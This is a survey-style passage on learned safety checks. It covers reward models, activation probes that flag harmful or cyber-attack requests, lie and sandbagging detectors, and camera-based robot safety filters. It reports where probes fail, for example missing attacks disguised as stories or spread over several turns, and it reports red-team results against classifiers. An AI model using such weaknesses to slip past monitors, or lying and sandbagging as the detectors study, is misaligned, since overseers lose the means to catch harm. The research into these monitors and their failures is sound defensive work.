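Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly helped in training. The team had built them from a different starting model than the language model being trained, or had trained them on different prompts. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly with the Tulu 3 model being trained, even though both families descend from the same base model. The team therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the finished model. An earlier study,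 *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench even went with worse results after training.

### From activations to a probe's verdict

A linear probe scores a vector of activations h with

s = w · h + b

and flags the text if s exceeds a threshold τ. In the notation used for robots, its margin function is ℓ(h) = τ − s, and the boundary of the unsafe region is a flat plane through the space of activations. Developers train the probe on texts labelled harmful or harmless, with the same kind of loss that gives the cost model its zero. A score of zero therefore corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, at least on text like the training data.

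Training a probe fits only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged, unlike training a reward model. The probe can use only features already present in the activations, but it needs very little compute. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they guarded.

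The developer first has to choose which layers the probe will read. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers of Beam, Reflection AI's language model, and kept layer 26. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, and their probe missed more attacks when they used fewer layers.

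*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) compared layers across several models. Later layers tended to work better in models trained to follow instructions, but not in a base model without that training. Accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points with the choice of layer and about 8 with the choice of language model.

A text has one activation vector per token, so the probe must also combine, or pool, many scores into one. Averaging is the simplest method, but it works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a long document. Suppose 100 tokens of a request score 5 each and the surrounding 99,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is −0.99, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score would catch the request, but it would also flag a harmless document if a single stray token scored high.

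Kramár and colleagues measured this trade-off with probes they trained only on short texts. The long texts in their tests were prompts filled with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
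| Highest token score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last three probes pass the activations through a small neural network before scoring them. The fourth, which the team selected for further experiments, computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. Training an attention probe directly on long texts also solved the problem, but it used 22 times as many resources as training on short ones.

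If a probe checks every token and one high score is enough to block a conversation, long conversations have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Alfano and colleagues therefore calibrate their thresholds on whole conversations. They start with separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's assistance, because harmless requests and harmless assistance get different scores. Then they shift both thresholds together until at most 5% of harmless validation conversations contain any flag.

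### Several boundaries at once

A single plane can't always separate safe text from unsafe text. Suppose a latent has two features, one for violence and one for fraud, and a text is safe if neither exceeds 3. The points (0, 0) and (3, 3) are safe, and (4, 0) and (0, 4) are unsafe. No straight line can separate the two pairs, because (2, 2) is halfway between the unsafe points and also lies on the line between the safe ones. Setting a limit on each feature solves the problem.

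Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, extend this idea to many features. Their Safety Polytope passes the activations through a small learned layer to get features f, and counts a text as safe only if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

Each inequality puts the safe texts on one side of a plane, and together the planes enclose a region with flat faces. With K = 1, this is a probe with one boundary. The training loss resembles the two-sided hinge loss for robots. A safe text must satisfy every inequality by some margin, while an unsafe text must violate the one the algorithm assigns to it. Although the labels only mark texts as safe or unsafe, some faces came to respond mainly to one kind of harm, such as kidnapping or bullying.

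The method also corrects the language model while it generates text. When the activations leave the safe region, an algorithm searches for the smallest change that brings them back, and the model continues from the changed activations. A robot's barrier filter similarly searches for the smallest correction that makes an action safe.

The team tested this on nine kinds of attack designed to get harmful answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral 8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2 1.5B. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. The training data for each model had included examples of the three most effective attacks, so not all nine were new. Ministral also produced incoherent text under many attacks, which may explain some of the improvement, since incoherent text rarely contains usable instructions.

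A neural network with about as many parameters classified the texts more accurately but protected the models less well when the team used it to correct activations. Tabbara and colleagues' robot filters showed the same mismatch between classification and protection. A boundary that classifies existing examples correctly can still be a poor guide to the direction a correction should take.

Adding faces improved protection only up to about 20 faces for Llama 2 and 30 for the other models. On a separate classification test, Ministral's accuracy rose from 76.8% with one face to 82.5% with 40, so a single plane achieved most of the accuracy. Many of the other faces rarely detected a violation in the training data.

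Uehara and colleagues tried to use fewer planes. They replaced the small learned layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a separate set of constraints for each of 14 categories of harm. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5 9B, the method ended up with two planes for 12 categories and three for another, and the last category had no result. Accuracy was between 95% and 99%.

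The team's combined model for all 14 categories used 36 planes and reached 94% accuracy, so the result above doesn't mean that two planes can describe all harm. Two may be little more than the minimum the method allows. The method chooses the number of planes by grouping the unsafe examples and measuring how well separated the groups are, and the standard version of that measure needs at least two groups. The results therefore don't show that one plane per category would have been worse.

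All these accuracy figures come from held-out examples in the same dataset. On a moderation test with 482 prompts, adding the planes to Qwen2 1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Three probes in use

The probes for Gemini read only the user's prompt, not the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues compared them using the weighted error described earlier, which was 2.6% for their selected probe and 6.2% for the simple averaged linear probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts, had an error of 2.0% but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

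The probe can also classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The errors are low because they are weighted heavily toward ordinary traffic. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and a much larger share of some other kinds of attack.

Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gives a score at every token of the request and the model's answer, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns dangerous, an ordinary loss would push the score for the shared opening towards a 50% probability of harm.

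To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by exp(z), where z is the averaged score. Suppose z is −3 at one position in the opening and 2 at a later one. The opening position then gets 0.7% of the weight and the later one gets 99.3%. The low score in the opening adds almost nothing to the loss if the exchange is harmful, but the high score later adds about 2.1 if the exchange is harmless. The probe therefore learns to keep its score low until harm appears and to avoid high scores in harmless exchanges.

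At equal refusal rates on ordinary conversations, this linear probe stopped almost as many recorded attacks as a separate classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers.

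The full system uses the probe to screen every exchange. When the probe's score is high enough, the classifier also reads the exchange, and a weighted average of both scores determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long run on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The probe's threshold can be this low because a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check.

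Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past the new system. They found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An older system, without a probe, had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the new system is more robust. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the old one.

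Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, by Alfano and colleagues, keeps a running summary u of the conversation. A small network reduces the 5,120 activations at each token to 64 features, and a recurrent network uses these to update u. The final score is again linear, w · u + b. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and the model it monitors has 501 billion.

The team divided conversations into chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. Probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating harm than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per conversation, but slightly worse at recognizing whether a conversation contained any harm.

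With the thresholds described above, the Iris probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read and judged each chunk, detected 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. But it still ranked chunks better when the team compared the two at equal false-alarm rates of up to 10%, so the extra flags don't fully explain its lead. The two performed almost equally on whole conversations, where the probe detected 94.1% of harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%, with similar false-alarm rates.

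The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because the same labelling procedure produced its training data and the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates on isolated cybersecurity requests, which differ from the long conversations in the probe's training data.

### Text so far and consequences to come

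Robot safety filters, reward models and probes all compute a score from a latent representation, and all learn what counts as harm from labelled examples or comparisons. A robot's filter also predicts the results of an action, while most reward models and probes score only the text they are given.

Chen and colleagues come closest to closing this gap in theory. They treat a "safe" label as a sign that the expected future penalty for continuing a text stays within a limit, which is similar to what the robot's value function measures. But the labels describe existing texts or the outcomes of past attacks, and the method doesn't simulate how a conversation might continue.

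In 2,828 harmful test conversations, the Iris probe's first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 10%, within that chunk in 56%, and after it in 28%. The probe flagged nothing in the remaining 6%. A late flag matters less when the harm is in the words, because a server can hold back each token until the probe has scored it, as Reflection AI did in its speed tests. But if an agent has already deleted a database, a flag on its next message comes too late to prevent the damage.

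## Whether the labels follow harm or the appearance of harm

The Iris probe's 93.1% detection rate measures agreement with labels, as do the accuracies of reward models and the robot's failure classifier. Random labelling mistakes do limited damage, since they tend to cancel out over many training examples. Systematic mistakes are worse because a classifier that copies them gets a lower loss than one that recognizes the harm itself, and the copied mistakes count as correct on a test labelled the same way.

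### From a fallen block to a written policy

Labels based on physical measurements track harm most closely. When a simulator detects that a block has fallen over, the label records the harm itself. The wax labels of Kim and colleagues were less direct because they relied on an average relation between infrared brightness and temperature. A thermometer could check that relation, but no instrument can check the decision that harm begins at 72°C. Every measured quantity needs a decision of that kind.

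The person who labelled images of the bag of sweets also recorded past events, but only those the cameras showed. If a sweet rolled out of sight behind the bag, the labeller would mark the frame as safe. The classifier learns from the same images, so comparing its output with the labels can't reveal this mistake.

The people who label text usually don't see any harm it causes. Annotators who compare two answers about explosives have to guess how a reader might use each one. They may prefer an answer because it is less dangerous or because it sounds more responsible, and the label is the same either way. The security experts who labelled attack prompts for Kramár and colleagues have a better idea of what a request could lead to, but they too judge only its wording. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong.

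Labels from an AI judge that applies a written policy are even further removed from real-world harm, because someone first has to write rules that define harm and a language model then has to interpret them. But the judge can label a million passages using the same rules.

### The labels behind the Iris probe

Alfano and colleagues labeled finished conversations in two stages. A language model first split each conversation into chunks at selected paragraph, sentence and code-block breaks. The judge then worked through the fixed graph of policy questions for each chunk, using the conversation up to that point as context. When an answer was uncertain, the judge moved to more specific questions or followed both branches.

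Suppose the judge can't tell whether a network's owner has authorized a scan. The judge then follows both the "authorized" and "unauthorized" branches. If the policy forbids the scan in both cases, the chunk gets the label "harmful". If the branches end in different verdicts, the chunk gets no label. The probe still processes an unlabeled chunk as context, but the training loss and the test exclude it.

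The 93.1% therefore covers only chunks on which the judge reached a single verdict. Chunks that leave a careful judge undecided are probably also hard for a probe, so leaving out many of them could inflate the rate considerably. Here the effect is tiny, because only 99 of the 117,290 request and assistance chunks in the test conversations had no label. If all 99 were harmful and the probe missed every one, the rate would fall to 92.7%.

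The judge's confident mistakes matter more. Agreement between all the branches shows that the judge's verdict was stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. The probe flagged 0.8% of the harmless chunks in entirely harmless conversations but 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm. When the team read some of these flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so the probe sometimes detects harm that the judge missed. But the team read only flagged chunks, so it couldn't find harm that both the probe and the judge missed.

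A small error rate among the "harmless" labels would change the result. If 2% of the 91,585 chunks the judge labelled harmless were actually harmful, and the probe caught half of those, the true detection rate would be about 90%.

Testing the probe on labels from another source, Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark, gives a partial check. The probe caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests there, compared with 94.7% of the harmful requests in Reflection AI's own test. The gap may come partly from different definitions of harm and partly from the form of the requests, since CyberSecEval uses isolated prompts and the probe was trained on long conversations.

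### What a word count can do

A cheap test shows whether a dataset requires anything more than vocabulary. Researchers train a second classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in the text, and compare it with the probe. A common choice is naive Bayes, which scores a text as

score = log(share malicious / share benign) + Σ n(w) · log( P(w | malicious) / P(w | benign) )

where n(w) is the number of times word w occurs. If "bomb" makes up 0.2% of the words in malicious prompts and 0.01% of those in benign ones, each occurrence adds log 20, or about 3. The order of the words has no effect.

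If this classifier does as well as the probe, word frequencies are enough to pass the test, so the probe's result is not evidence that it responds to meaning, though it still might.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with naive Bayes classifiers. They trained the probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt, using malicious prompts from seven public collections and benign ones from four others. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of collections. Probes on the first layer, where the network has barely begun to combine words, still reached 94% to 98%.

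The team then tested the probes on collections outside their training data. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B classified between 7.5% and 29% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench as malicious, depending on which malicious collection they were trained on. For the 70B version, the range was 0.5% to 13%. These figures use a fixed threshold, so part of the drop may come from lower scores across the whole new collection rather than from a weaker ability to rank malicious prompts above benign ones.

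The team also ran a more direct experiment to separate harm from phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing too. The table gives the share of prompts from the AdvBench collection that the probes classified correctly.

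| | Harmful originals | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts that kept the phrasing of harmful ones. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words like those that caused errors in Tsatsos's probes.

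This is strong evidence that these probes learned phrasing and vocabulary, but weaker evidence about probes in general, because the training data contained no harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones. A probe could separate the two groups by any difference between the collections, and the loss did not favor harm over style. The language models themselves could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe.

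### Probes that carry over better

If a model can tell whether an input is malicious when asked, a probe might do better by reading the model's activations right after it is asked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested this by adding a short instruction after the user's message and reading the activations at the end of the instruction. One version told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The server discards the instruction before the model answers the user, so the conversation doesn't change.

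The pair used 13 collections of prompts and always tested on a collection they had left out of training. The instruction raised the AUC by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5 9B, whose probe already scored close to the maximum. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, for example, Llama's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

Even without the instruction, David and Fomin got an AUC of 0.81, whereas Wang and colleagues found that performance collapsed with the same language model on the same collection. At least two differences could explain this. David and Fomin trained on many collections instead of two, and they reported AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

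David and Fomin's most surprising result is that telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either letter, worked about as well as an instruction that named malice. An unrelated fact about the ocean added nothing for Llama. The gain therefore can't come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. But because the "A" or "B" instruction never mentions harm, the result is also poor evidence that the probe detects harm, and they don't claim that it does.

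Kramár and colleagues addressed the phrasing problem by including in their training data harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. On new questions of this kind, their selected probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same text. A probe that responded only to alarming words would do much worse. Phrasing could still help the selected probe, though, because a request to explain a past breach is also worded differently from a request to carry one out.

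The team ran the opposite of the bread experiment, keeping the harm and changing its appearance. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story, and an automated check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of the plain attacks. The probe missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, while Flash missed 20.7%. Disguise makes the task harder for anything that reads the request, but it raised the probe's miss rate nearly three times as much as Flash's.

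The probe also missed 26% of conversations that become malicious over several turns, even though its training data included conversations of this type. Yet it missed only 2.4% of attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks, which are standard tricks for getting around a model's refusals. That is a lower rate than for plain attacks, perhaps because the jailbreak itself looks suspicious.

Alfano and colleagues measured how much the source of the training data affects a probe's performance. They used the AUC for false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. A probe trained only on conversations from their automated attack system scored 0.937 on new conversations from that system and 0.698 on conversations from real deployments and outside vendors. Training on a similar number of chunks drawn from all these sources raised the score on deployment and vendor conversations to 0.836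 and barely lowered the score on attack-system conversations. This gain is much larger than the one from David and Fomin's instruction, although the two studies used different measures.

### Lies told under instruction

Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the speaker believes, which nobody can observe. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so the failure set has to be defined partly by whatever counts as a belief in a language model.

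Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, those answers may only be a trained reflex. A model told to play a dishonest character may be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one might still be honest.

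Researchers often avoid the problem by telling the model to lie. Liars' Bench, a dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), contains such lies and several other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes for four language models on the instructed lies in Liars' Bench. In these examples, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the conversation) tells the model either to be honest or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

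On new statements of this kind, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.99. Without further training, the same probes averaged 0.67 on other kinds of lying. In one of these, a model picks a wrong answer because the user has announced a harmful purpose. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 there, no better than chance. More training examples made the results on new kinds of lying slightly worse on average.

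These probes had outperformed a classifier that used only word counts from the question and reply. That classifier reached an AUC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the language model, and access to activations added between 0.08 and 0.21. But the improvement may not come from information about lying. The language model has processed the instruction to deceive, so its activations can carry traces of that instruction, which the word-count classifier had no access to. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly detect the instruction. For Llama, performance fell least on the one new kind of lie whose system prompts can also include an instruction to lie.

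Bad labels may explain some of the drop. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports label noise in the Harm Pressure setting, where users state a harmful purpose. A low AUC there could reflect errors in the probe, the labels, or both.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what such probes detect instead of lies. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and write the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. A probe for truth should prefer the first. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored far below chance on two of the other four tests.

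The team then trained a probe on simple facts, adding examples in which obeying the system prompt meant giving the wrong answer. This probe had an AUC of 1 on the brackets test. It also reached 0.976 on a test in which the model played characters such as a flat-earther and the correct and incorrect answers both followed the same prompt. Three earlier probes scored below chance on that test.

The team counts an answer the model gives while playing a flat-earther as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Smith and colleagues doubt that this kind of role-play is deception. The score of 0.976 therefore shows that the probe separates true from false answers under the team's definition, which is useful for catching misinformation but doesn't measure intent to deceive.

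Detectors that don't read activations have similar trouble. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples and trained Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?". The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. The detectors generalized best between situations that looked alike, such as two in which a model denies an ability it has.

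Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies by automatic signs, such as an answer that changed under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. The researchers write that they "find it difficult to trust even our best labels".

Sometimes the shortcut is to recognize which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in a detector of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. The detector caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model.

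### Scores and outcomes

Nakamura and colleagues could evaluate their robot without using the labels, by counting the sweets on the table. Language-model studies mostly count judgments of harm. For example, Dai and colleagues report a fall in harmful answers, meaning answers that annotators judged harmful.

Alfano and colleagues come closest to measuring real outcomes. In some of their conversations, the agent's commands ran inside an isolated container, so a command to delete a file deleted it. The labels still came from a judge reading the transcript. In another test, the security company Gray Swan attacked Reflection AI's model with its own system and used its own judge to decide which attempts succeeded. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 succeeded, and the probe flagged all but 87 of those by the end of the model's response. Agreement with a separate judge is better evidence than agreement with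 the judge whose labels trained the probe, but both judges assessed only text.

None of these language-model studies checked whether requests, flagged or accepted, led to actual harm. Such a study would be difficult because once a constraint blocks a request, nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer. Investigators could instead start from known break-ins or frauds, find the conversations that contributed to them, and check how the constraint scored those conversations. This would reveal some of the harmful requests the constraint missed, but only where someone had discovered the harm and traced it to a conversation. It would not identify needless refusals.

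## What the encoder leaves out

If an encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same representation, a constraint written in that representation will classify both the same way and be wrong about one of them. Perfect labels, a larger classifier, more training data or a different threshold can change which state is misclassified, but they can't remove the error.

The remedy depends on whether the sensors failed to record the difference between the two states or the encoder discarded it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that a second encoder reading the same observations can recover information the first one discarded, but not information missing from the observations.

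### Harm the camera doesn't show

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an earlier version of their paper on hot wax and spilled rice, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a car that can drive over a hot plate. The car heats up on the plate and counts as burnt once its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An infrared image shows the heat directly. In the ordinary colour image, an overheated car looks burnt only after it has left the plate.

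A cool, stationary car started on the plate with a safety filter controlling it. A filter trained on both kinds of image accelerated the car off the plate before it overheated, but one trained on colour images alone stopped the car on the plate, where it overheated.

The Bellman equation explains this behavior. In colour images, the classifier can recognize a burnt car only outside the plate. Staying on the plate therefore keeps the margin positive, while driving off may lead to an image that the classifier marks as a failure, so staying has the highest value. The filter had learned to avoid images classified as failures by keeping the car on the plate, which caused the actual failure.

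The real robot with the pan of wax had the same problem. With only a colour camera, its filter failed in 85% of 20 trials. That is a small sample, but the filter with an infrared camera never failed, and the difference is too large to be chance. The colour-camera filter took control from the task policy well before the wax overheated, on average, but it did so at widely varying temperatures. Its safety policy then usually left the pan where it was.

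Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because you can't tell from the latent whether the current state is safe. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that a similar gap caused many of the remaining spills in their bag-of-sweets test, because the cameras can't see inside the bag. A more severe failure occurs when the cameras can't see the bag's open end.

### How much an observation reveals

A developer can look for an estimation gap before putting a filter on a robot. Kim and colleagues do this with mutual information:

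I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the safety label, X is the observation, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, which is 0.61 bits if 15% of images show overheated wax. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image. I is the difference between the two, so dividing I by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes, from 0 for a useless sensor to 1 for a perfect one.

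Nobody can compute H(Y | X) exactly for camera images, so the team estimated it with a linear probe. They froze the world model's image encoder, trained the probe to predict the probability of failure from the encoder's output, and adjusted those probabilities on separate recordings. Their estimate of H(Y | X) was the probe's average log loss on new recordings. Even the best probe's loss can't fall below the true remaining uncertainty, so this method tends to underestimate how much information the images carry about failure.

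For the wax, the ordinary camera scored 0.221 and the infrared camera 0.801. The two together scored 0.853.

Plain accuracy made the colour camera look much better. The same probe classified 87% of the colour images correctly, compared with 97% of the infrared images. But its balanced accuracy on the colour images, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe images, was 63%, and always answering "safe" would score 50%. The two measures differ because most images show safe wax, and a classifier can get those right without any information about temperature. Suppose 15 of 100 images show overheated wax, and a classifier recognizes four of them along with 83 of the 85 safe ones. It would be right 87 times but miss 11 of the 15 failures, and its balanced accuracy would be 62%.

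In the earlier version of the paper, the mutual information estimate for wax came from only four test recordings. A linear probe can also miss information that a larger classifier could use, so a low score is weaker evidence that information is absent than a high score is that it is present.

### Training with a sensor the robot won't have

The simplest way to close an estimation gap is to give the robot the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tried using the infrared camera only during training. Their world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. With a filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera.

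This training can't add temperature information to a colour image, and the normalized mutual information was still only 0.15. However, the model's predictions of consequences became reliable. On forecasts 16 steps ahead, its F1 score for safety outcomes was 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model that received infrared images as input. A plausible explanation is that the model learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk of overheating and leaving it there doesn't. A robot can use that to choose the right action without knowing how hot the wax is. The team couldn't determine whether the improvement came from better latents or from better predictions of how they change.

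The filter that had infrared only in training was often more cautious than necessary. Failure began at an infrared brightness of 0.75, but this filter intervened at 0.522 on average (standard deviation 0.208), so it often lifted the pan long before it had to. The filter with the infrared camera intervened at 0.695 on average (standard deviation 0.073). The low mutual information correctly indicated that the filter without the camera would time its interventions badly, but not that it would prevent overheating every time.

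### Harm that shows only once it happens

A camera can show rice spilled on a table, but it can't show whether an opaque bottle contains rice, and so whether tilting it will cause a spill. The latent representation therefore reveals a failure that has happened but not one that is about to happen, which Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap.

Overall scores again hid the difference between a world model that used only a camera and one that also used a touch sensor. The F1 score for predicting safety outcomes was 0.988 with the camera alone and 0.991 with touch added. The scores were close because the two models disagreed on only about 1% of the test samples. On those samples, the camera-only model was wrong three quarters of the time.

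The gap was clearer when the team had a robot tilt a filled bottle 50 times. The camera-only model predicted a low probability of failure for many of the movements that caused a spill, even though its classifier could recognize spilled rice.

To fix this, the team recalibrated the filter without changing the world model. The filter allows a movement if the predicted probability of a spill is below a threshold ε, and otherwise the robot holds still. The team used conformal calibration on the 50 recorded spills to set ε so that the filter would accept at most about 12% of spill-causing movements. This allowed an ε of 0.24 with touch but required 0.02 with the camera alone, so the camera-only filter blocks a movement even if the predicted probability of a spill is only 2%.

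Both filters then came close to the target. With a filled bottle, each allowed 7 of 50 pours. With an empty bottle, which can't spill anything, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 and the camera-only filter allowed 9. Calibration had limited the misses, but it couldn't help the camera-only filter tell a full bottle from an empty one, so that filter refused 82% of the harmless pours.

### What the camera shows and the encoder discards

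In the maze test with the ball and the block, the block is plainly visible in the images, so the information is lost in the encoder. In the world model's latent space, the distance between the two scenes in a typical pair is about 1/100,000 of the distance between hazard scenes from different pairs.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tried to recover the block in two ways. In the first, they added the safety labels to the world model's training, but the resulting filter was right about both scenes in only 10% of pairs. In the second, they left the world model unchanged and trained a separate, smaller encoder on the safety labels. The filter that used this encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

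An average miss rate can hide what an encoder leaves out. Each filter accepted about 2% of all hazards, as the team had calibrated it to do. But the filter on the world model's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, while the filter with its own encoder accepted 2.9%.

A latent can contain everything a task requires and still lack something that safety requires, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that a popular training method allows this to happen. The method trains a world model to predict its own next latent instead of the next image. A second term in the loss keeps the latents spread out, because otherwise the encoder could give every image the same latent, which the model could predict perfectly.

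A system might have two quantities, one that shrinks by 10% at every step and one that grows by 10%. An encoder that keeps only the shrinking quantity can have perfect predictions and well-spread latents, so both terms of the loss reach their minimum. But it leaves out the growing quantity, which is the one a controller has to correct. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues show that a controller that uses only the latent can stabilize the system if and only if the encoder preserves every quantity that doesn't die out on its own.

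The proof shows that training can produce such an encoder, but not that it usually does. The team also trained models on two small linear systems, one of them a simplified cart balancing a pole. In both, the model misrepresented the unstable direction, and the controller built on that model failed to stabilize the system.

Their remedy is an extra loss that trains the model to infer the actions a robot took during a short sequence from the sequence's first and last latents. In linear systems, if the model can do this exactly and the training actions are varied enough, the encoder must preserve every direction that the actions can affect in that time. The loss helped in their experiments, but it doesn't protect everything that matters for safety. The world model in the maze already had this loss and still discarded the block. Pushing the ball never moves the block, so a model can infer the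 pushes without tracking the block's position.

### What a latent guarantee is worth

A filter that keeps the latent in a safe region provides a guarantee about the latent model. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* shows how much of this guarantee still holds when the model is imperfect.

Suppose a barrier function φ is positive for latents that the filter classifies as safe. The filter keeps the latent model's predicted rate of change of φ at or above −αφ, where a larger constant α allows φ to approach zero faster. If the model is exact, φ never becomes negative.

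Let γ be the largest gap between the latent's true motion and the motion the model predicts. If L is the steepest slope of φ, this gap can make φ fall faster by at most Lγ, so the true rate of change is at least −αφ − Lγ. This bound is zero when φ reaches −Lγ/α, so φ can't fall any further. A designer who wants φ to stay above zero in the real system therefore needs a safety margin of Lγ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder reduces the positions and headings of both cars (six numbers) to their relative position and the controlled car's heading (three numbers). The barrier function measures distance, so L = 1. An unmodelled disturbance pushes the cars together at up to 1 unit per second, so γ = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter must be set to a distance of 5. In the simulation, the disturbance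 always pushed in the worst direction, and the cars still stayed at least 4.5 units apart.

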